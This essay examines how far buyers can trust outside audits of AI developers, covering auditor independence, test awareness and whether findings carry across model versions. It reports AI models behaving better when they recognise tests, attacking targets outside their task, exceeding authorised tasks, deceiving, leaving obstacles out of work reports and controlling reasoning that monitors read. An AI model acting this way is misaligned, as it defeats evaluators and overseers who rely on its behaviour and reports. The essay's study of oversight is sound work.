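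Training can also make good results harder to interpret. OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models not to scheme, and the models then acted covertly less often in tests. But *The Evaluation Differential* points out that the models also became more aware of their situation. Some of the improvement may have come from models learning to behave well when they recognized a test.

Running more tests may not expose a dangerous model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test. Suppose it recognises 80% of tests. If it recognised each one independently, there would be an 89% chance that it mistook at least one of ten tests for real use. But if it recognises a style that auditors share, such as tidy instructions and a convenient opportunity to do harm, it may recognise all ten. A second auditor who writes her own tests in the same style would then add almost no evidence.

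Auditors can avoid the problem in two ways, both of which require more than ordinary access. They can change a model's internal activity to weaken its recognition of tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which this made a model's behaviour more like its behaviour in real use. They can also examine records of what the model did while working for customers or staff. These records have gaps too, since the model may never have had the opportunity to do what the auditors fear, but they don't depend on the model mistaking a test for real use.

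### Which differences between auditors help

Access probably matters most for claims about the company's conduct. If three auditors all read the same selection of documents, an omission will mislead all of them. One auditor who can choose which records to open may therefore be more useful than two additional auditors who can't. The hospital should also ask whether the auditors received their information separately, because three teams that interviewed the same briefed employee have only one source between them.

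For claims about a model's behaviour, using different methods matters at least as much. AuditBench gives direct evidence for this, and Littlewood and Wright's calculations suggest the same. An attack on a safeguard, an examination of the model's internal activity and a search of real usage records can each fail, but probably for different reasons. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to set their own measures and criteria, because an auditor who checks only the tests the developer chose will repeat any mistake the developer made in choosing them.

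Anthropic and OpenAI once ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and Anthropic says OpenAI's results helped it learn about limitations in its own models. This is Anthropic's own account, and the two companies are hardly independent auditors, but Anthropic had little reason to publicize weaknesses that its own tests had missed.

Using different staff for each audit protects against one person's carelessness, but gives less protection against mistakes that many people make. Knight and Leveson's programmers worked separately and came from two universities, yet they still made the same mistakes. AI evaluators belong to a small field in which people read the same papers and use the same public tools. A team that includes a fraud investigator or a hospital safety officer might notice things that a second team of machine-learning researchers would miss, though nobody has yet shown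 this for AI audits.

Separate funding mainly affects what auditors are willing to report. If every auditor needs the same developer's goodwill to keep working, that shared dependence can lead them all to leave out the same problem. Buck says that Redwood Research could survive if developers refused to work with it officially. An auditor in that position can, without risking its survival, fail a claim that others have passed. But it still needs access, because a critic who sees only public documents may miss the same problems the paid auditors missed.

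The number of firms involved can also overstate how many times each claim was checked. In a joint financial audit, two firms share responsibility for one opinion, but they may duplicate some of the work and divide the rest. If two AI auditors, each with a 40% miss rate, split a developer's claims in half, each claim gets only one check and the miss rate stays at 40%. If both check every claim, the rate falls to 16% with independent misses, or 25% with the shared blind spot in the earlier example. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors form consortia when no single organisation has all the necessary expertise. This is sensible, since a specialist will miss less in her own field. But when a biologist, a security firm and a governance expert sign one report, each claim in it may have been checked only once.

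### How to read disagreement

When auditors disagree, they may have answered different questions. Li and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 records from two well-known tests and asked it about the motivation behind each interaction. It almost never said that the purpose was to measure a model, with scores between 0 and 0.05. When they asked where the same records came from, it identified them as tests, with scores above 0.89. One auditor could have reported that the model recognised almost none of these records as tests, and another that it recognised nearly all of them, and both would have been accurate about the question they asked.

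Auditors may also treat missing information differently. Buck recalls that AI Lab Watch, a project that scored developers on safety, at first rated Google poorly on security because the company had disclosed little about it. Some people at Google DeepMind found the rating less credible for that reason. Another reviewer with the same evidence might have guessed that a company of Google's size had good security and scored it well. Readers need to know how an auditor scores missing information before they take a low score as evidence of poor security.

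If the disagreement is real, the hospital shouldn't automatically side with the majority. Suppose auditors wrongly reject 10% of true claims and pass 40% of false ones, and their errors are independent. Two auditors pass a claim and the third rejects it. Of the 1,000 claims in the first example, about 57 true ones and 29 false ones would produce this pattern, so the hospital should be 66% confident, less than the 70% it started with. If the two auditors who passed the claim used the same test on the same data, so that the second pass adds no evidence, the hospital's confidence should fall to 47%.

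The hospital will usually learn more from the reason for the rejection than from this calculation. If the third auditor found a record that the others never saw, their passes are almost no evidence about it. If she based her conclusion on a test that the others can rerun, they should rerun it. A good explanation can even remove the disagreement. METR estimated faster progress at Anthropic than the company did, and the disagreement was resolved by the explanation that METR had counted unreleased models.

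Some auditors may not reach a verdict. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model had mentioned being in a test so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. A count of passes and failures would leave out this refusal, but the reason for it applies to every other auditor who used similar tests. If two of them had passed the model, the hospital should ask how they dealt with the problem before counting either pass.

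## Whether a finding about one model holds for the next

When a hospital buys a developer's fifth model and outsiders have audited only earlier ones, trusting the developer's claims about the fifth means assuming that it resembles the audited models in whatever makes the claims true. Even a hundred audits of the fourth model would not remove the need for that assumption.

### What a clean record would prove if the models were alike

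Suppose the assumption holds, and some fixed share *t* of the developer's models live up to the claim that they do not work covertly against their instructions. The hospital has no idea what *t* is and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so before any audit it is 50% confident in any given model. Suppose also that auditors never make mistakes. For a given *t*, the chance that *n* models in a row pass is *t*ⁿ. Averaged over all values of *t*, the chance of *n* passes is 1/(*n* + 1), and the chance of *n* + 1 passes is 1/(*n* + 2). Dividing one by the other gives the chance that the next model passes after *n* others have:

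confidence in the next model = (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

This is Laplace's rule of succession. The table also shows the result for auditors whose misses are independent and who each pass 40% of false claims, the same miss rate as in the earlier examples.

| Models that passed | Confidence in the next, perfect auditors | Confidence in the next, 40% miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 83% | 73% |
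| 5 | 86% | 77% |
| 20 | 95% | 92% |
| 98 | 99% | 98% |

Four clean audits by perfect auditors leave a one-in-six chance that the claim is false for the fifth model. To be 99% confident that the claim holds for the next model, the hospital needs 98 clean audits, or 165 if the auditors miss 40% of false claims.

No developer has released 98 frontier models. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to its system card on 22 September, and followed with GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. Even at that pace of five models in eleven weeks, collecting 98 clean audits would take about four years, and most would cover models that hardly anyone still used.

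The figure of 98 depends on the hospital's starting point. If it began 70% confident rather than 50%, and held that view just as weakly, it would need 58 clean audits. The number falls much further if the hospital thinks there is an even chance that this developer's claims are *always* true, and has no idea what *t* is if they aren't. Its confidence after *n* clean audits is then 1 − 1/(*n* + 2)², which reaches 97% after four and 99% after eight.

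People who favour developer-level trust are in effect arguing for that more generous starting assumption, because they think a company's habits can make all its claims true. They may be right about some companies, but most of the confidence after eight audits would come from the assumption, so they need evidence about the company to support it.

### Why rising capability breaks the calculation

The rule of succession ignores the order of the models, but that order matters a great deal for claims about what a model cannot do, because developers build each flagship model to do more than the last.

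Suppose that one of a developer's next ten models will be the first that can do something dangerous, and that each of the ten is equally likely to be the one. If auditors find that the first eight can't do it, the chance that the ninth can is 50%, because the ability must arrive with either the ninth or the tenth. The rule of succession would put that chance at only 10%. In this example, each model that passes makes it more likely that the next one will be dangerous.

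Something similar happened in 2026 with a test that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had spent five months building. The test simulates a company's computer network, and the model has to break into it. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that a setup error gave the two Astra models more access at the start than AISI had intended, which made the test easier. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol's failures did not predict how its successor would perform, and AISI's own prediction was wrong.

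OpenAI did not assume that its earlier ratings would carry over to a new model either. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol and previous models "High" for cyber capability, one step below its top level, "Critical". In August 2026, after testing the next model, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out "Critical".

### When the new version really is better

Engineers face a milder form of the problem when they replace old software with a version they expect to be more reliable. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-Based System Is Replaced…* (2020), Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and Zhao warn that an assessor who starts from her beliefs about the old version and then tests the new one may end up too confident, even if the new version is certain to be better.

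In a simplified example, an assessor thinks an old program is equally likely to be flawless or to fail once in every 100 uses. If it is flawless, so is the new program. If it has the fault, the programmers have made that fault ten times rarer, so the new program fails once in every 1,000 uses. Either way, the new program is at least as good as the old one. The new program also passes 1,000 tests without a failure.

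If the assessor reuses her beliefs about the old program, she will reason that a faulty program would almost certainly have failed at least one of the 1,000 tests, and she will put the chance of a fault at about 0.004%. But a program that fails once in 1,000 uses has a 37% chance of passing all 1,000 tests, so the chance that this one is faulty is 27%. She would need about 10,000 clean tests to bring that chance down to 0.004%.

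When AI developers try to train bad behaviour out of a model, they may only make it rarer. Each use of the new model would then be safer, but a test long enough to expose the problem in the old model could easily miss it in the new one. The example also makes the AI case look easier than it is, because an engineer can sometimes establish that a replacement is no worse than the original, while a new model may behave worse than the one before.

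### How behaviour changed across OpenAI's models in 2026

Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, AISI tested how often the model attacked simulated targets outside its task without being asked. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. AISI ran fewer tests on GPT-5.5, so that model's true rate may not be zero. A buyer who expected GPT-6 Astra to behave like GPT-5.6 Sol would have underestimated its rate of complete attacks by a factor of more than four.

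These rates do not predict how often customers would see such attacks. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block this activity, and the model may have detected signs of a simulation and behaved differently. The rate also fell substantially when AISI told the model that anything not listed was off limits, as Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports.

OpenAI's own tests of the same two models suggest the opposite. The company built one evaluation from what it learned in the Hugging Face incident. It reports that, without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its permitted targets in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI also found Astra significantly less likely to take harmful actions in realistic browsing and office tasks.

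Both sets of results can be correct. Astra may be better than its predecessor at respecting clear limits but worse at respecting vague ones. If so, the hospital can't safely apply a finding from one test to another, even for a single model, unless it knows how clearly the testers worded their instructions.

Another weakness of a test built from a past incident is that it mostly shows whether the developer has fixed a known problem. AISI warns that a full assessment also requires "spotting novel failures that have not occurred in prior models". In AISI's own tests, Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and it sometimes took an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement as approval. The two older models never asked, so the wording of that reply had not affected their results.

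### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. It had begun releasing the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, less than four weeks earlier. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the new model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. It also did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, according to the Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

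The case partly supports both sides. The hospital would have learned little about GPT-6.1 from an audit of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour, even though GPT-6.1 looks like a small update from its version number. But OpenAI's release procedure caught the problem, and the company gave up a planned launch because of it. Auditors of a whole company hope to find a procedure that can stop a release. One success doesn't show how many problems the procedure misses, though, and outsiders learned of this success from OpenAI.

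Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. The system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes the model as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. How a model reports its work was one of the two areas where GPT-6.1, the version OpenAI shelved, had fallen short. OpenAI evidently considered GPT-6.2 good enough, but a buyer cannot tell from a comparison with GPT-6 how much it improved on GPT-6.1.

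Even an unchanged score can mean less for a newer model. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. thezvi expects tests to become more misleading over time, and argues that similar scores therefore indicate a decline. His argument is plausible, but it would not apply to tests of skills that a model has little reason to hide.

A safeguard can also weaken when the developer uses it with a new model. OpenAI asked Apollo to assess, among other claims, whether the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning works best if the model cannot easily control what it writes there. OpenAI tested for this control by instructing models to modify their reasoning. Financial Express reports that, on reasoning of moderate length, GPT-5.5 Thinking succeeded in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%.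 An auditor who had approved such a monitor for GPT-5.5 might have been right at the time, but would have needed to reassess it within months.

Other safeguards improved. OpenAI reports that, on a set of attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%. A buyer who relied on the older figure would have been too pessimistic about GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra then lost some of this resistance, and OpenAI had to adjust which requests the model refuses.

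### What happened when regulators certified the maker

In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began a pilot of something close to developer-level trust. According to RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*, the pilot was meant to find out whether the FDA could clear medical software based on how much it trusted the manufacturer. Companies that passed an appraisal would get a shorter review of each product.

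Nine companies volunteered for FDA's software precertification pilot. FDA staff met their software engineers, security teams, clinical specialists and customer service staff, and looked at how each company designed, tested and maintained its products. FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) lists the kinds of performance data this produced, including complaints, defects, security and rollbacks (withdrawals of a faulty update). The agency learned more from data showing that a company's procedures worked over time than from reading the procedures.

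The FDA concluded that it could use information about a company's development process when reviewing several of that company's devices. But it could not rely on an appraisal of the company to replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices, and it was not ready to identify low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough. Similarly, a hospital could accept earlier evidence about how an AI developer tests its models, but it would still want to know how often a new model gets doses wrong.

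Summaries of the appraisals also caused trouble. FDA reviewers could work with a bare statement that a company had passed, or with a detailed report. Anything in between left them with more questions than answers, especially if they had not seen an appraisal themselves. A bare statement is convenient, but the reader has to trust the appraiser completely.

The pilot was not a fair test of the whole idea. FDA had few devices to study and could not require companies to provide extra information. It had not fixed its criteria before the first appraisals, and it ended the pilot partly because a full programme would have needed a new law. FDA also assumed that rigorous processes result in safe software, and the pilot was too small to establish whether the companies with the best processes made the safest devices.

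That premise limits how much even perfect audits of a company can achieve. Let *k* be the probability that the developer followed a sound procedure for the fifth model, *a* the probability that its safety claim is true if it did, and *b* the probability that the claim is true if it didn't. Then

confidence = *k* × *a* + (1 − *k*) × *b*.

If *a* is 80%, *b* is 30% and *k* is 70%, the hospital should be 65% confident. Audits of the developer can raise *k*, but even if they make the hospital certain that the developer followed its procedure, the hospital should be only 80% confident. Raising its confidence further requires testing the fifth model or showing that the procedure catches more unsafe models than the hospital thought.

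### Audits that never looked at the implants

The companies in the FDA pilot were volunteers that had little reason to lie. By contrast, Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of breast implants, deceived its certifier for years. Under EU rules, the German firm TÜV Rheinland assessed PIP's quality system, its procedures for designing, making and checking implants. It visited the company eight times between November 1998 and January 2008, according to the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017). PIP knew about every visit in advance, and TÜV Rheinland never inspected its business records or had an implant examined.

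In 2010 the French authorities found that PIP had been making implants with industrial silicone that did not meet the required standard. Purchase records might have shown auditors what the company was buying, and a laboratory could have analysed an implant from the production line. The auditors made neither check on any of their eight visits, so all eight had the same gap. The court held that EU law did not generally require a certifier to make these checks or to arrive unannounced, although a certifier would have to act if it had evidence that the implants might not comply.

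A developer could show AI auditors a careful release procedure and complete paperwork, then release a model with weaker safeguards. Auditors who approve the procedure without checking the model customers receive could miss the change. Comparing the released model with the one in the test records would reveal little about the next model, but it would show whether the developer's records can be trusted.

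### A promise that changed

Audits of a company also become less useful when its management changes the rules. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage the risks of increasingly capable models. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would not pause under the new policy if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

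An auditor could have confirmed that Anthropic was following its policy in full the day before the company rewrote it, and anyone counting on a pause would still have lost that protection the next day. A record of following a policy is therefore only weak evidence that the policy will stay the same, even when there is a reasonable argument for changing it. In this case, a pause by one careful company might only have let a less careful one take the lead.

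A certificate could deal with this by naming the version of the policy the auditors checked and lapsing when the developer replaces it, as Brundage and colleagues propose for other changes. The hospital could also write the promises it needs into its contract, so that the developer couldn't withdraw them on its own. That would work for a promise to report incidents, but a single hospital could hardly get a developer to promise to pause.

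### When European rules let a developer skip an outside check

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, specifies when a finding about one model can replace a check on another. Its safety and security chapter requires independent outside evaluation of the most advanced models. A developer can skip this evaluation for a particular risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already met the code's requirements. A developer is also exempt if it looks for a qualified evaluator and can't find one.

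To count as similarly safe, the new model has to meet three conditions:

- The developer does not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm in question.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on simple tests of the relevant capabilities, apart from negligible differences.
- The developer knows of no difference in the model's design, abilities, tendencies, uses or safeguards that it could expect to raise the risk.

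The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that a developer will usually have the information needed to compare two models only when both are its own. In practice, most exemptions will therefore let a developer rely on an earlier examination of one of its own models. The code still requires the two models to be alike, so a developer can't qualify on its good reputation alone.

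The condition on test scores makes the rule much narrower than general trust in the developer. The rule could exempt a smaller, cheaper version of an examined model, but it should not exempt a clearly more capable successor, which is usually the model people worry about most. If the hospital's fifth model is only a faster version of the fourth, exempting it would be fairly reasonable for risks that depend on capability.

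The rule is weaker for behaviour. GPT-6.1 Astra would have failed the third condition because OpenAI had tested it for deception and knew it was more deceptive than its predecessor. A developer that tests less thoroughly will know of fewer differences, so it may find the exemption easier to claim even though it most needs an outside evaluator. Outsiders may also struggle to check the claim because, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the code does not require developers to publish summaries of their safety reports for models that qualify.

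One fix would be to require new behavioural tests before granting the exemption, with an outsider choosing some of them. This would cost less than a full evaluation and make it harder for a developer to benefit from not looking for problems.

### Which findings carry over

Findings about a company's routine work can hold through several releases, but findings about a model's abilities and behaviour need new evidence much sooner.

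| Finding | Reason it might hold for the next model | When someone should check again |
|---|---|---|
| The company protects its stored models from thieves | The same staff and systems guard the new model | When the systems change or likely attackers become more capable |
| The company records and reports incidents | The same team follows the same procedure | When the procedure changes, and after any serious incident |
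| The company runs the tests it promises before release | The release procedure is the same | When the policy changes or the company shortens its schedule |
| A safeguard blocks misuse or detects covert behaviour | Some filters and monitors may be the same | With every new model |
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | The new model may be no more capable | With every more capable model |
| The model stays within its instructions | Its training may be similar | With every new model, and after further training |

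Whether a security finding applies to the next model depends on the kind of security. If an auditor finds that a company controls access to its stored models well, that finding probably applies to the next model too. FDA's experience suggests reviewing each product's resistance to attack separately. Containment, which means keeping a model inside the systems where it is supposed to work, depends on the model as well as the company. AISI warned that sandboxes, the closed environments developers use for containment, could become less reliable as models get better at escaping them. An unchanged sandbox that held the fourth model may not hold a more capable fifth.

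Findings about incident reporting carry over more easily because an auditor can compare a company's internal records with what it told regulators. The EU code requires signatories to report serious incidents, within two days if they affect critical infrastructure, and to keep the reports for at least five years. An auditor could therefore check whether the company reported promptly across several models. The comparison only covers incidents the company noticed, so if a model is better at hiding what it does, the company could miss incidents and still have a perfect reporting record.

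## Whether auditors chosen and paid by the developer report truthfully

A hospital that relies on audits of an AI developer assumes that the auditors reported what they found. But the developer usually chooses the auditors, decides what they can see and has some say over what they publish, and it sometimes pays them. An auditor is independent to the extent that the developer can't influence her appointment, pay, access or publications. Influence over any one of these can make a report too favourable, even if nobody lies.

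### How honest auditors come to write flattering reports

Suppose two honest auditors disagree about how worrying an inconclusive test result is. A developer that knows their views can hire the less worried one, who will then report exactly what she believes. Some developers also have a say over individuals. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that, in many cases, OpenAI can approve each member of the outside teams it engaged in November. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, so it has a conflict of interest of its own.)

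The power to approve auditors lets a company keep out a particular critic, though approval may be no more than a security check. Carl Bass, a partner at the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, objected to some of the energy company Enron's accounting. Enron complained about him, and in 2001 Andersen took him off its work for the company. Enron went bankrupt that December.

Payment is more likely to bias an auditor's judgement than to make her invent facts. An auditor who hopes for another contract can help the client by deciding a few close calls in its favour, and she may not notice that she is doing it. In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010), Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman found that people's judgements shifted towards the interests of the party they were affiliated with, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Participants' private judgements matched their public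 statements, which suggests that they believed their own biased assessments. Appealing to auditors' integrity therefore won't help much with this bias.

A developer can also limit what an auditor reviews. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR staff and a Redwood Research employee working for METR spent six days at OpenAI. METR says their review left out several things, including earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's plans for fixing the problems. According to Mother Jones, the team had so much material that it handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which it considered far less reliable than human researchers. METR was open about these limits, but someone who read only the findings might have assumed that the team had looked at everything.

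A developer that controls publication can mislead readers by omission. In 2024 OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI wrote to test models. The contract stopped Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's role until around the time OpenAI announced a strong score on the problems. The score may have been accurate, but early readers of Epoch's work could not take the arrangement into account. OpenAI used its control more lightly in the Hugging Face review. According to the statement reproduced by Pacifici (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the company removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from redactions that METR pointed out.

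### When a choice of auditors makes a pass worth less

Several auditors can be worse than one if the developer chooses which reports to publish. In the earlier example of 700 true claims and 300 false ones, the hospital could be 97.3% confident in a claim passed by three independent auditors, each with a 40% miss rate. If the developer instead orders the same three audits in private and publishes a single favourable report, a false claim has a 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, chance of getting at least one pass, compared with 40% for a single audit.

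| Audits ordered | What the developer publishes | False claims that get a published pass | Confidence in a claim with a published pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The report, whatever the result | 120 | 85.4% |
| 3 | One favourable report | 235 | 74.9% |
| 10 | One favourable report | 298 | 70.1% |

Every auditor in the table is truthful. The hospital sees the same document in each row, but when ten audits were done, the document barely raises the hospital's confidence above its initial 70%. Requiring developers to announce each audit before it starts would help. OpenAI named its four assessors in advance, which makes it harder to withhold an unfavorable report.

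An auditor may become more lenient if it knows the developer could hire another auditor, so the developer often won't need to order extra audits. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers they failed.

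Research on credit ratings is more divided. Companies that issue bonds pay agencies to rate them, and for decades Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the business. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Becker and Milbourn found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting which companies would default. But in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015), Bae, Kang and Wang found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings once they allowed for differences between industries. Fitch may have grown in industries where ratings were rising anyway.

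AI evaluation in 2026 differs from both markets. Few organisations can do the work, and a developer under public pressure wants an evaluator whom critics respect. OpenAI would gain little by replacing METR with an unknown firm. That could change if governments license many certifiers and buyers treat every certificate as equal. Developers would then be in much the same position as New York drivers, who need a passing result and don't care which garage gives it.

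### What happened when Gujarat changed the rules for auditors

The best evidence comes from a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required certain factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the environmental regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator to change these rules for some factories and compare the results (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

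The study covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random 233 of them came under the new rules, and the other 240 continued to hire auditors as before. The new rules had four parts:

- **Assignment.** The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- **Central payment.** Auditors received a fixed fee from a common pool, set high enough to cover the cost of real measurements.
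- **Back-checks.** Engineers from independent colleges revisited a random selection of factories soon after the audit and measured the same pollutants again.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the back-checks.

Under the old rules, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit. They found 7% of factories over the limit for particulates (smoke and dust), when 59% actually were. Even if every violation they reported was real, they passed 88% of the factories that broke the limit. A passing report therefore gave the regulator almost no information about whether a factory complied, since at most 44% of the factories that passed were complying, compared with 41% of all factories.

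Across all the pollutants, 29% of the readings under the old rules falsely showed compliance. The new rules reduced that share by about 80%. Factories' emissions also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator. This matters for AI because audits are meant to make developers safer as well as to inform buyers.

Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time. They reported more truthfully at factories under the new rules and continued to understate emissions at the others. The improvement therefore came from the rules, not from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

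The experiment can't show which rule caused the improvement, because assignment, central payment and back-checks all began together, and the fee changed as well. A government that adopted only central payment might get most of the benefit or none of it. Accuracy pay came later, but every auditor under the new rules became eligible for it at the same time. Comparing the two years therefore can't cleanly separate its effect from that of auditors gaining experience or learning that the back-checks were real.

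The AI case is harder to predict for two reasons. First, an engineer can measure a chimney's emissions, but no instrument can measure whether a model would work covertly against its instructions. Second, many of Gujarat's auditors were cheap commercial firms in a system that hardly anyone expected to work, whereas METR and Apollo have reputations to protect, and many of their staff chose the work because they worry about AI. The Gujarat experiment is therefore weak evidence of how often METR and Apollo misreport, though it is still a good reason not to rely on goodwill to keep them independent.

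### Who pays, and how well the auditor knows the client

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories that supply international brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the brand paid. They also reported fewer when a member of the team had audited the factory before, when the team had less training, and when the team was all male.

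These are associations, and factories that agree to pay may differ from the others. Bond ratings provide a cleaner comparison. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies whose bonds it rated, while S&P kept charging investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged the companies, S&P's ratings were lower on average. After S&P switched, its ratings rose and the gap closed.

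The factory study's finding that returning auditors report fewer violations raises a concern about embedded evaluators. Someone who spends four months inside a developer learns where the important records are and whom to ask, but she also gets to know the people whose work she is judging, which may make her more lenient. The study doesn't show whether familiarity did more good than harm, since returning auditors may find fewer violations partly because the factory has fixed the old ones. AI audit teams could compromise by keeping some experienced members and regularly adding others who have never worked with the developer.

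### When the auditor's reputation isn't enough

Arthur Andersen's work for Enron is a counterexample to the usual defense of developer-paid audits, which is that an auditor depends on its reputation and so won't risk a scandal to keep one client. In 2000, Andersen earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other services, together well under 1% of its worldwide revenue. By that reasoning, it should have been willing to lose Enron. But the partners who handled the account stood to lose a far larger share of their own income and standing than the firm did.

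A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in 2002 because the firm's staff had shredded Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and given up its audit business. The damage to its reputation ruined the firm, but too late to protect Enron's investors, and it also hurt thousands of employees who had never worked on Enron's account.

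Buyers can also trust a seal for years without learning that it is weak. The company TRUSTe charged websites a fee to certify their privacy practices. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results*, Benjamin Edelman (2011) compared TRUSTe's list of certified sites with an independent dataset of sites that sent spam or distributed harmful software. Sites with the seal were more likely to be untrustworthy than sites without it (5.4% compared with 2.5%).

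TRUSTe's seal could attract bad websites without anyone at TRUSTe favouring them, because an easily obtained seal is worth more to dubious sites that want to look respectable than to honest sites that already have a good name. The Better Business Bureau's rival seal had stricter requirements and did not have this problem. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped its promised yearly recertification in more than 1,000 cases. For AI, the danger is greatest with voluntary certificates that cost little and require few changes. The hospital should ask how many developers have applied for a certificate and failed.

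### Paying auditors to be vigilant

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) explains why rewarding auditors for each unsafe developer they catch could fail. It models regulatory markets of the kind Hadfield and Clark proposed. In the model, AI companies learn how careful each private regulator is and adjust their behaviour accordingly.

In a simplified case, a vigilant auditor spends $600,000 on each developer and would catch any unsafe practice, while a careless auditor spends nothing and catches nobody. Developers act safely if their auditor is vigilant and unsafely if the auditor is careless. If the government pays a bounty of $2 million for each unsafe developer caught, the vigilant auditor never earns it, because her clients are safe. She loses $600,000 on each client, while the careless auditor breaks even. Over time only careless auditors remain, and developers act unsafely.

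Bova and colleagues recommend paying every auditor unless the government discovers that she missed something she should have caught. Suppose the payment is *g*, vigilance costs *c*, and the government discovers a careless auditor's miss with probability *r*. The vigilant auditor earns *g* − *c* and the careless one earns (1 − *r*) × *g* on average, so vigilance pays if

*r* × *g* > *c*.

If the payment is $2 million and the cost is $600,000, the government has to discover more than 30% of misses. If it discovers only 5%, the payment has to exceed $12 million per audit. A smaller payment would be enough if the auditor also had to pay a fine for each miss. Compulsory insurance works similarly, because an insurer pays for harm it failed to foresee.

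The model omits how the government would discover misses. Waiting for accidents won't work for rare disasters, since a careless auditor could collect her fee for decades before one happened. Gujarat's back-checks raised *r* by repeating the measurements straight away. An auditor's pay can depend on her vigilance only if someone else regularly looks for what she missed.

### How AI evaluators get their money

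METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Its money comes from foundations, individual donors and the UK AI Security Institute, with a small part from a contract with the European AI Office. It also has a policy of not taking payment for reviews such as the one at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. It does accept large amounts of free model use from developers, which is worth real money. A developer could withdraw this, though METR could probably replace it more easily than access to internal models.

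The Hugging Face review shows that a developer can have influence over a reviewer it doesn't pay. OpenAI first gave METR's team two days on site and then invited it back twice. METR had no fee to lose by being critical, but OpenAI could have responded by not inviting the team back.

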